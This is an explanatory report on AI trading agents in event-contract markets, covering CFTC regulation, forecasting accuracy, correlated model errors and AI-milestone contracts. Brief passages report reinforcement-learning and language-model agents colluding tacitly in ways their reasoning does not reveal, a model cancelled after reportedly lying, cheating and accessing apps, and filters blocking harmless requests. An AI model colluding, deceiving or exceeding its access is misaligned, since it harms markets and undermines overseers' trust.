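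The most useful precedent is *CFTC v. Vartuli*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000. The company sold Recurrence, a program that gave customers buy and sell signals for currency futures, and its advertising urged them to follow the signals without second-guessing. The court held that the company had to register. It rejected a free-speech defence because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. An AI trader goes further than Recurrence because it also places the order.

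CFTC rules exempt an adviser from registration if it neither directs clients' accounts nor tailors advice to their circumstances. A newsletter that publishes the same forecasts for everybody would qualify. An agent that reads a customer's balance, chooses the stake and sends the order would probably fail both conditions if the company that runs it controls those decisions. The rules also exempt advisers who have had no more than 15 clients in the past year and do not present themselves to the public as advisers.

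The result therefore depends on the business as well as the software:

| Activity | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Running an agent on one's own money | No registration as an adviser |
| Giving away code, with no compensation or profit | Probably no registration |
| Selling a program that carries out rules the customer wrote | Often no registration, depending on how much advice comes with it |
| Charging many customers for an agent that chooses their trades | Probably a trading adviser |
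| Seeking or accepting customers' orders for an exchange | Possibly an introducing broker |
| Pooling customers' money for an agent to trade | Probably a commodity pool operator |

The model's developer is the hardest party to classify. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not obviously sell trading advice, but its chatbot may recommend a specific contract to someone who has described their finances. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig expects many new tools that let people get financial advice and develop strategies through chat. He indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and advice.

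Registration would not solve the airline case. Several courts have held that one fraud provision for trading advisers does not require scienter, but that provision protects the adviser's clients. In the airline case, the client made a profit, and the people who lost money were strangers to the adviser.

### Earlier rules for automated trading

The CFTC once planned much more direct control of trading software. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading in November 2015, after incidents such as Knight Capital's in 2012, when faulty code cost the stockbroking firm more than $400 million in under an hour. The rule would have required some automated traders to register, to test and monitor their programs, and to set limits on orders. They would also have had to let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect their source code without a subpoena.

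Trading firms objected strongly to the source-code requirement because their programs were valuable secrets. In 2016 the CFTC proposed a narrower version. Inspectors would need a subpoena or a special order approved by the commissioners, and the rule would apply only to firms averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day. That threshold made sense for futures contracts, which can each represent tens of thousands of dollars. But 20,000 event contracts at $0.30 cost only $6,000, so the same threshold today could cover some fairly small traders.

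The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three general risk principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders against risk controls before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. These principles suit a program that floods the market with orders, and they would also apply if thousands of similar AI traders did so at once. But the airline scheme involves two unremarkable trades, so it could pass every check.

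The 2015 proposal might not have caught it either. Source code can reveal a fixed trading rule, but an AI trader's behaviour depends largely on a model with billions of numerical settings and on the model's latest input. An investigator would learn more from the agent's logs.

In a December 2024 advisory on AI, CFTC staff reminded exchanges, clearing houses, brokers and other regulated firms that their existing duties apply whether they build an AI system or buy one. Its examples of AI uses included order matching, market surveillance and communicating with customers. A broker therefore cannot blame its software supplier, but the advisory created no new duties and was not addressed to unregistered customers who run their own agents.

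### The October 2026 forum

AI agents were a main topic at the first of the CFTC's Frontier Forum public roundtables, held on October 28. The CFTC (2026) announced on September 21 that the roundtable would cover "artificial intelligence and agentic finance", with the aim of promoting innovation while protecting market participants.

The forum's agenda had two sessions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). One was about how "Super Intelligence", the CFTC's term for the advanced systems under discussion, might affect trading, price discovery and risk management. Newsroom America's *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum* (2026) adds that participants were to discuss the CFTC's own role in responsible adoption. The agenda proposed no rule, but the other session was about whether the CFTC's framework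 applies to trades that agents make for people, and how it would apply, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

Michael Passalacqua, head of the CFTC's Innovation Task Force, was due to open the event. The listed speakers included Andrew Kayiira of the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for investment funds, and three chief executives, Kush Bavaria of Ornn, Brett Harrison of Architect and Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute. Innovation Council Action, Tempo, OneChronos and Hedera also had places on the list. Many of these organisations build trading, computing or blockchain products, so they know the technology well and have a commercial interest in how the CFTC regulates it.

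To illustrate the problem, Selig described a refrigerator that earns rewards on a holding of the cryptocurrency Ether and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions and how regulators could find the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role.

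Selig also saw benefits, since agents could give small traders and businesses risk-management tools that institutions already have. The dangers he mentioned included agents making unexpected choices in changing markets, similar models trading in the same direction, and trading too fast for surveillance to follow easily. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions.

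John Lothian News reports that the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, in August, included proposals to replace manual audits with formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification. This could establish that an agent's software never exceeds a spending limit or never sends a message outside an approved list, but not that a report is true or that a model will always behave honestly in situations nobody specified.

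The plans Selig described at the same meeting included changes to Part 38 of the CFTC's regulations, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Part 38 contains the 2020 risk principles, so it would be a natural place to require exchanges to label orders from AI traders or to make owners keep their agents' logs.

The CFTC's main relevant proposal since the forum has been the retail-protection package of December 3, titled "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification" according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) does not list responsibility for an agent's trades among the package's subjects, but people can use the 60-day comment period to ask the CFTC to cover companies that sell trading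 agents to the public.

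## Whether AI traders make prices more accurate

Even if every AI trader obeyed the rules, the growth of AI trading could make event contract prices more or less accurate. A price becomes more accurate when someone with information not yet reflected in it has enough reason to trade. AI makes such information much cheaper to find, but it may also lead many traders to make the same mistakes, or leave too little profit for anyone who does original research.

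### The case for better prices

AI traders could help most in neglected markets, where the money at stake is too little to pay a person for an afternoon's reading. Suppose a trader spends $9 worth of time researching a question and can buy about 200 contracts before the price corrects. The price must be wrong by 4.5 cents to cover the research, plus about 2.75 cents to cover the spread and fee on a contract priced near $0.50. Nobody has a reason to correct an error smaller than the total, about 7 cents. If an AI trader does the same research for 10 cents, that threshold falls to about 3 cents. Even cheaper research would lower it little further, because nearly all of what remains is trading costs.

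AI traders can also move prices while people are asleep, for example after reading a court ruling published at night. Language models can help find related contracts whose prices are inconsistent, as in Saguillo and colleagues' election test.

A few well-informed traders may be enough to make prices more accurate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real prediction markets. Informed traders were a small minority, but the markets that had them produced better forecasts than those without them.

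### AI forecasts compared with experts and prices

These benefits depend on AI traders forecasting well, and until recently most did not. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than someone who knew only how often such events happen.

AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Metaculus held a tournament from January to April 2026 that compared a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots couldn't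 copy them. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness in the comparison.

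A trader that forecasts as well as an expert may still not improve the price, because the price may already be more accurate than both of them. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and most participants see the price from ten days before their forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a participant would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the scale used, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

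| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price they were shown. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

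Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that luck is less likely to explain their results because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard. The prices may also be easier to beat than Kalshi's, because only one of their four sources, Polymarket, is a real-money exchange.

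AI systems may also be slower than the favourable case assumes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which tested models on live questions in a system called Prophet Arena, found that the models' probabilities were well calibrated but adjusted to new information more slowly than the markets did as settlement approached.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price can still improve the price if their errors are different enough. Suppose the price is typically wrong by 10 points and an AI trader by 12. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of the two forecasts is typically wrong by about 9.5 points, which is better than either. If the correlation is 0.9, the average is typically wrong by about 10.7 points, which is worse than the price alone. In general, giving some weight to the less accurate forecast helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical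 error to the larger, which here is 10/12, or about 0.83.

### Shared mistakes

The same principle applies among AI traders. Suppose n forecasts each have an error variance of s, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The average forecast then has an error variance of

s × (r + (1 − r)/n)

When the traders' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero, and averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the error variance to a hundredth of s, the variance of a single forecast. When r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.604 × s, about the same as averaging 1.7 independent forecasts. Adding another thousand traders with the same correlation would make almost no difference.

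*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 past Metaculus questions. The correlation averaged 0.77 between pairs of models, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

That probably exaggerates how alike their judgements were. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently misjudged a series of 50% chances by about 10 percentage points each, their errors measured this way would have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but these come from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is not fair.

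*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Better AI traders may therefore bring less variety of opinion to a market.

The models' forecasts still differ considerably. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a Prophet Arena question about whether AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026. Given the same evidence, the models' estimates ranged from 35% to 75%. In the Metaculus tournament, combining a few bots seemed to help. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, partly because the extra bots were weaker forecasters.

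Averaging traders' estimates does not remove a bias they all share. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of Yes by 7 to 14 points on average. Under the price formula in Smart and colleagues' simulation, AI traders with an 11-point bias toward Yes who held 40% of the money in a market would raise the price by 4.4 points, even if nobody tried to manipulate it. The traders' owners could easily correct a constant bias once they had measured it. A mistake about a single event, such as one that arises when every model relies on the same false report, is much harder to notice.

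People who consult AI models could carry the models' errors into their own trades. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' estimates, but a general movement toward the truth could explain the change. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out an influence. Many more people now use these models, and ordinary traders may rely on them more than Metaculus's experienced forecasters did.

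### When AI traders rely on the price

The models that Yu and colleagues tested received current prices along with the news, as many AI traders do. One trader can sensibly learn from the price, because it usually reflects more information than that trader has. But if most traders do so, the price may never reflect new evidence.

Suppose a contract trades at $0.50 and an AI trader estimates from its own research that the event has a 70% chance of happening. If it gives the market price 90% of the weight, its final estimate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70%, or 52%. With an ask of $0.51 and a fee of 1.75 cents, buying is profitable on average only if the true probability is above about 52.75%, so the AI trader doesn't buy. A thousand others could reach the same estimate through independent research and also not buy, even though their combined evidence that the price is too low would be very strong.

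Dominus mentions one ForecastBench entry whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The entry may have copied those prices, but a good independent forecast should also be close to a good price. Either way, a trader whose forecasts were this close to market prices would have little reason to trade and would contribute little information of its own.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, models traders who can either pay for information about an asset's future return or infer it from the price. If the price revealed everything, those who paid would do no better than those who did not, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and one trader could profit by buying some. The market settles between these extremes, with the price just inaccurate enough that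 the profit from buying information covers its cost.

In this model, cheaper research makes prices more accurate, which supports the case for AI traders. AI greatly reduces the cost of reading published information, but it does much less to reduce the cost of interviewing a thousand voters for a poll.

Suppose a poll costs $5,000, and the pollster plans to recover the money by buying 50,000 contracts that are each 10 cents too cheap. If AI traders infer from the first 10,000 purchases that the buyer has information, and push the price to its correct level, the pollster makes $1,000 on the trades and loses $4,000 overall. The price reaches the correct level sooner this time, but the pollster has no reason to pay for the next poll.

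Research on financial markets supports both sides. Galanis cites a 2018 study by Weller that found algorithmic trading can discourage investors from gathering information, and a 2025 study by Dugast and Foucault that found abundant data makes prices more informative. He also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information. If busy event markets are similar, AI traders that read only public sources would mostly add information that prices already reflect. They can add more in markets where no other trader has read those sources.

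### Trading less aggressively without an agreement

AI traders could also have good information but trade on only part of it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two trading programs that were given each asset's exact value. The programs traded a new asset each period alongside traders who bought and sold at random, investors who paid little attention to news, and a market maker who set the price.

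Buying heavily pushes the price toward the asset's true value and reduces the profit on each unit. Even competing traders therefore hold back somewhat, but they would earn more if both held back further. The programs could not communicate. Each kept a table that rated every trade it could make in every situation, and updated the rating after each trade:

new rating = 0.99 × old rating + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best rating available next period)

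This method is called Q-learning. The programs tried many trades at random at first, then increasingly chose the one with the highest rating.

The trading programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first appeared when there was little random trading and many inattentive investors, so that the last price showed whether the other program had traded heavily. Each program learned to trade gently after a modest price movement and heavily after a large one, so a program that broke the pattern soon lost money. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on average, but one of 2.5% or more set off heavy trading by both programs. When the researchers hid the previous price, the extra profits disappeared.

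In noisier markets, the programs traded too cautiously because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When a program traded heavily and took a large loss through bad luck, it gave heavy trading a low rating and stopped trying it, so the rating was never corrected. Good luck caused no lasting error, because the program kept repeating the trade until the rating fell to its proper level.

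Both patterns reduced liquidity and made prices less accurate. In one setting with little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, which was three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this behaviour collusion when there is no agreement or intent. That distinction matters for the law, but prices are less accurate whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues' comparison also accounts for ordinary caution, because the competing traders in their benchmark already limit their trading to protect their profits.

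The result may have limited relevance to event contracts. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into a stable pattern. A contract that repeated every 15 minutes would take about 570 years to provide 20 million periods. A firm could train its programs in a simulator first, but they would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals rather than real ones. Many event markets also have more than two serious traders, and a newcomer who trades on the full value of their information can take the profit the others leave.

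Language models learn a great deal about competition during training, so they don't need to learn from millions of trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing sellers quickly raised them above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents kept prices 22% above that level. The figure was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one reduced the figure to 10%, and pairing language models with Q-learning programs ended the coordination.

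Those agents were setting shop prices rather than trading on information, so the percentages do not carry over to event contracts. But the results suggest that the risk of collusion is greatest when a few similar AI traders repeatedly trade against each other, as they might in daily temperature contracts. Dou and colleagues also argue that firms whose trading systems share the same models may more easily coordinate without meaning to. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that models' written reasoning is not enough to reveal collusion, so an exchange could not rely on the agents' logs to detect it.

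### If people stop trading

People who expect to lose to machines may leave the market, which would reduce liquidity. In the Glosten and Milgrom model, the spread in dollars equals the share of traders who know the outcome. With 10 informed traders and 90 others, the spread is 10 cents. If half of the others leave, the informed share rises to 18% and the spread to 18 cents, which gives the remaining 45 uninformed traders more reason to leave.

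Informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons, so if those people left, there would also be less money for research. If only well-informed traders remained, each would have to ask why anyone wanted to take the other side of a trade, and trading might stop.

AI market makers could offset this by competing to offer better prices. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, early studies found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads in stock markets. But liquidity can disappear when traders most need it. High-frequency traders worsened the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices, though they did not start it. Galanis also cites experiments by Colliard and colleagues in which algorithmic market makers struggled to learn competitive prices.

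Fast traders can also drive market makers away by trading at their outdated prices the moment news breaks. An exchange could reduce this risk with batch auctions, which collect orders for a short period and fill them together at one price. However, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes how prices for small and medium-sized companies became more accurate after Taiwan's stock exchange abandoned batch auctions in 2020. Individual investors in smaller stocks lost more after the change. Exchanges that list thinly traded event contracts might face the same choice between accurate prices and protection for slower traders.

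There is no good evidence yet that people are leaving event markets because of AI. October's record volume suggests there is no general decline in trading, but it came largely from sports contracts and parlays, which many people buy for entertainment. Researchers would have to look separately at markets on politics, science or economics to see whether well-informed people are leaving those. A sponsor that wants a forecast on one of these subjects could keep the market open by paying for an automated market maker, which would cost at most $693 per question with the settings in the earlier example.

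AI traders will not necessarily fill the gap. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) ran pilot tests with GPT-5.2 agents and found that those told to avoid risk rarely traded event contracts and put most or all of their money into the alternatives on offer. The main experiment did not include these agents.

### Markets made up entirely of AI traders

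Experiments in which all the traders are AIs have had mixed results. Galanis cites a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which language models kept an asset's price close to its true value in a setting where people usually create bubbles. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six AI agents in each market, found both sensible prices and speculative bubbles, according to Galanis's summary.

Galanis's own experiment is closer to an event market. Three AI traders took turns trading a contract with an automated market maker. Each had part of the information, and together they had enough to know the outcome. To get the price right, they had to work out from each other's trades what the others knew.

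In one version, each trader knew one of three signals, and the contract paid only if all three were Yes, which they were. The first trader should put the chance at 25%, because the other two signals are each as likely to be No as Yes. Galanis's markets opened at $0.30, $0.50 or $0.70, so this trader should bet on No until the price of Yes falls to $0.25. The second trader should infer from this price that the first signal is Yes, and raise the price to $0.50. The third can then infer that both earlier signals are Yes and raise the price to $1. The AI traders did not always manage this, and the median final price was $0.73. In two easier versions, the median market priced the correct outcome at almost $1.

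In the hardest version, each trader knew the other two signals but not their own, and the contract paid if exactly two of the three were Yes. All three were again Yes, so the contract was worthless. The first trader saw two Yeses but could not tell whether there was a third, so the right price was $0.50. The second trader was in the same position and had no reason to change the price.

The third trader can work out the third signal by considering what the second trader would have done if it had been No. The first trader would have set the price at zero after seeing two Noes but set it at $0.50, so the second and third signals can't both be No. If the third signal had been No, the second trader would have known that their own was Yes and raised the price to $1. They left it at $0.50, so the third signal must be Yes.

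The AI traders mostly failed to work this out. The median market gave the correct outcome a price of $0.50, no better than a coin toss. Letting them send messages or giving them more rounds made no significant difference. People also struggle with such problems, and most manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

These puzzles are neater than real events, where traders' information usually overlaps and is unreliable. But the puzzles isolate a skill that real markets need, because a price can combine what different traders know only if those traders learn correctly from each other's trades.

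In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hardest one. When the earlier models failed, they often pushed the price strongly toward the wrong answer, while the newer ones tended to leave it near $0.50. A price near $0.50 is less misleading, but someone who sees only the price cannot tell whether the event is as likely as not or the traders could not combine what they knew.

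## Markets on AI milestones

An AI milestone contract is an event contract on AI progress, such as a model's release date, leaderboard rank or benchmark score. Little money trades on these contracts. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports an October volume of $96,867 for Kalshi's contracts on the month's top model. Polymarket's equivalent market traded $4.2 million, down from $36.3 million in December 2025.

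Prediction markets as a whole grew quickly over the same months. Their supporters have long hoped that more bettors would make prices more accurate, as Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) recounts, but the amount of money bet in markets on AI has been falling.

### The contracts now trading

The busiest contracts depend on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, each contract names one model and pays $1 if that model leads Arena's leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Polymarket's contracts name a company and use the leaderboard at noon.

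On November 24, three Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, were at or near the top of Arena's text leaderboard. Polymarket's Google contract would pay if any of them finished first, while a Kalshi contract on Carbon would lose if Argon finished first. Kalshi does not list every model, and in July, September and October 2026 every model it had listed lost. Polymarket paid holders of its Anthropic contract in July and September and its Google contract in October. Anyone who treated Kalshi's prices as probabilities that had to total 100% would have been misled in all three months.

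Other contracts cover coding scores, release dates and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. Kalshi also has a contract on whether AI will solve another of the unsolved mathematics problems in the FrontierMath collection. ClearMarket, which tracks contract terms, showed less than $10,000 of trading at each of the contract's three deadlines in June. Prices for several of these contracts appear in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒, and in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a digital wallet that displays Kalshi's markets.

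| Contract | What settles it | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the best model at the end of November (Polymarket) | Arena's text leaderboard | Google 97%, November 24 | DeFi Rate |
| Company with the best coding score on December 31 (Kalshi) | LiveBench, an automatically marked benchmark | Anthropic about 60%, late August | 商傳媒 |
| AI solves another FrontierMath open problem (Kalshi) | Kalshi staff | 35% to 77% depending on the deadline, June | ClearMarket |
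| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | OpenAI's own announcement | 44%, spring 2026 | Solflare |

Tie-breaking rules can decide which bets pay out. Kalshi ranks models by Arena's Rank (UB) column, which counts how many models are better by more than the margin of error and adds one. Several models can therefore share first place. On November 24 Carbon scored 1,539 and Argon 1,528. If each score had a margin of 7 points, Carbon's could be as low as 1,532 and Argon's as high as 1,535, so the two would tie. Kalshi would then pay the full dollar on the model with the higher score, although by Arena's statistics the difference could be due to chance. Polymarket's final tie-breaker is the alphabetical order of the companies' names, which would favour Anthropic over Google.

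Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* rules handle ties better by splitting the dollar payout between the tied companies. But all nine of the market's contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. In late August the model in fifth place belonged to Abacus.AI, which had no contract in the market.

### Forecasting the settlement

A price can be a good forecast of how a contract will settle but provide little information about AI progress, so its accuracy as a forecast and its usefulness as a measure of progress need separate tests.

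Some evidence suggests that the monthly leaderboard prices forecast well. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that on October 13, Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic a 23% chance. Google won. Anthropic had won the previous eight months, so the market price did better than a forecast that Anthropic would win again.

One month proves little, however, and a market's record should be compared with simply predicting each month that the last winner will win again. In DeFi Rate's table of results from August 2025 to October 2026, the winning company changed only twice, so that prediction would have been right 12 times out of 14. A market whose favourite usually wins may therefore add little to what the leaderboard already shows, especially in the last days of the month.

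Longer forecasts were harder. In January 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of the year with Google's Gemini at 51% and xAI's Grok at 24%, leaving about 25% for everyone else. Anthropic took first place the next month and kept it until October. A reader could have learned little from the January price about the following eight months, though the price was not necessarily wrong, because events with a chance of 25% or less do happen.

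Very unlikely outcomes are also hard to price. For the week ending July 6, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* market showed Claude at 98 cents, ChatGPT at 2 cents and three other models at 1 cent each. Those prices add up to $1.03, and since a contract cannot trade for less than a cent, a model with no real chance of winning still appears to have a 1% chance.

### What a price says about progress

A leaderboard rank is relative, so if every company's models improved by the same amount, no rank would change. On Kalshi, versions of Claude Opus 4.6 won every month from February to June, but those results don't show whether the field as a whole had advanced.

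The gaps between ranks are also small. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead like Carbon's over Argon means users would prefer the leader's answer about 51.6% of the time. The contracts use the leaderboard without style control, Arena's statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. A model can therefore rank higher by giving answers that look better, whether or not they are more accurate.

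The company that wins the contract does not necessarily lead the field. In November 2026, while Google was trading at 97% on Polymarket, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Traders were right to ignore that result when pricing the contract, because ARC-AGI-3 and Arena's text leaderboard measure different things.

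A contract's wording matters even for a single model on a single test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Suppose an exchange had listed a contract on whether any model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November. The 100% score would settle it as Yes if the rules accepted any score that ARC Prize had verified, but not if they required the standard setup. A trader could have forecast the model's abilities perfectly and still lost by misreading the rules. A Yes-or-No contract also doesn't record the 30-point gap between the two setups, which is the useful fact for someone who wants to understand AI.

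Safety measures can also change a model's benchmark score. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended it three days later because of US export controls. When the model returned on July 1, it had new safety filters that sometimes blocked harmless coding requests. It led LiveBench's coding table in August with 85.99, and 商傳媒 reports that some experts believe this score already reflects the filters. A company could change its rank by loosening or tightening such a filter, without changing what the underlying model can do.

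The same problem is worse for release dates. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

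A hypothetical contract on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October, trading at $0.85 the week before, could have been fairly priced on the public evidence. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within the same month, so another release in October looked quite plausible. OpenAI's private decision to cancel the model would have made the contract nearly worthless.

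The model existed, and OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement at working without human help, so it would have been wrong to read the fall in price as bad news about AI's capabilities. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the contract would still have settled as No because it named a different model.

### Who knows, and who decides

The people who decide the outcome of many of these contracts also know it first. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* rules, the AI company is the settlement source. A closed test version does not count as a release, but giving the model to only some paying customers does. A company could therefore make the contract settle as Yes by giving a small group of subscribers access to the model the day before the deadline.

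Kalshi's AGI contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and the announcement itself counts as proof. Polymarket's version also relies mainly on official information from OpenAI, but it allows for a consensus of credible reporting, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. By June, 504 traders had traded $78,000 in that market. Its price reflects both the chance that OpenAI builds such a system and the chance that OpenAI finds it useful to say so. Kalshi has also written rules for a contract on whether one of four leading AI developers will pause development. Its settlement sources are the four companies and the New York Times.

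Leaderboard contracts depend on the votes of thousands of people, so control over their outcomes is more widely spread. But developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, so staff at the developer and at Arena may know how a model performs before traders have heard of it.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the article at length, says Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. This remains the clearest case of an AI company employee betting on inside knowledge, because the employer investigated it and had access to its own records.

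The evidence for a wider pattern of insider trading is less direct. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 Polymarket positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

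The browser bets are hard to attribute to luck, although the 13 wallets could belong to one person or to several people who had heard the same rumour. The total of 77 is weaker evidence because it can't be judged without knowing how many similar accounts lost, which is also true of the suspicious military bets.

The Information found a smaller case in December 2025. A handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. They were a tiny part of the betting on the latest OpenAI model, which The Information said had reached nearly $10 million that week. Their owners may have had inside information, or they may have followed the rumours that come before most launches.

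OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Other technology companies have been extending their share-trading policies to prediction markets too. A ban on all bets about the employer would be easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule, because an employee accused of using confidential information can say that the bet was only a hunch. OpenAI's public statement covers only employees' personal gain, and leaves open whether the company or an AI agent working for it could trade. Rule 180.1 might not apply if a company bet on its own launch, because nobody would have misappropriated the information.

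The exchanges have become stricter as well. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once said that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 bars anyone who holds material non-public information or works for a settlement source, according to Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. The settlement source for a leaderboard contract is Arena. An engineer at Google or Anthropic is barred only if they hold such non-public information, which Kalshi would have to prove.

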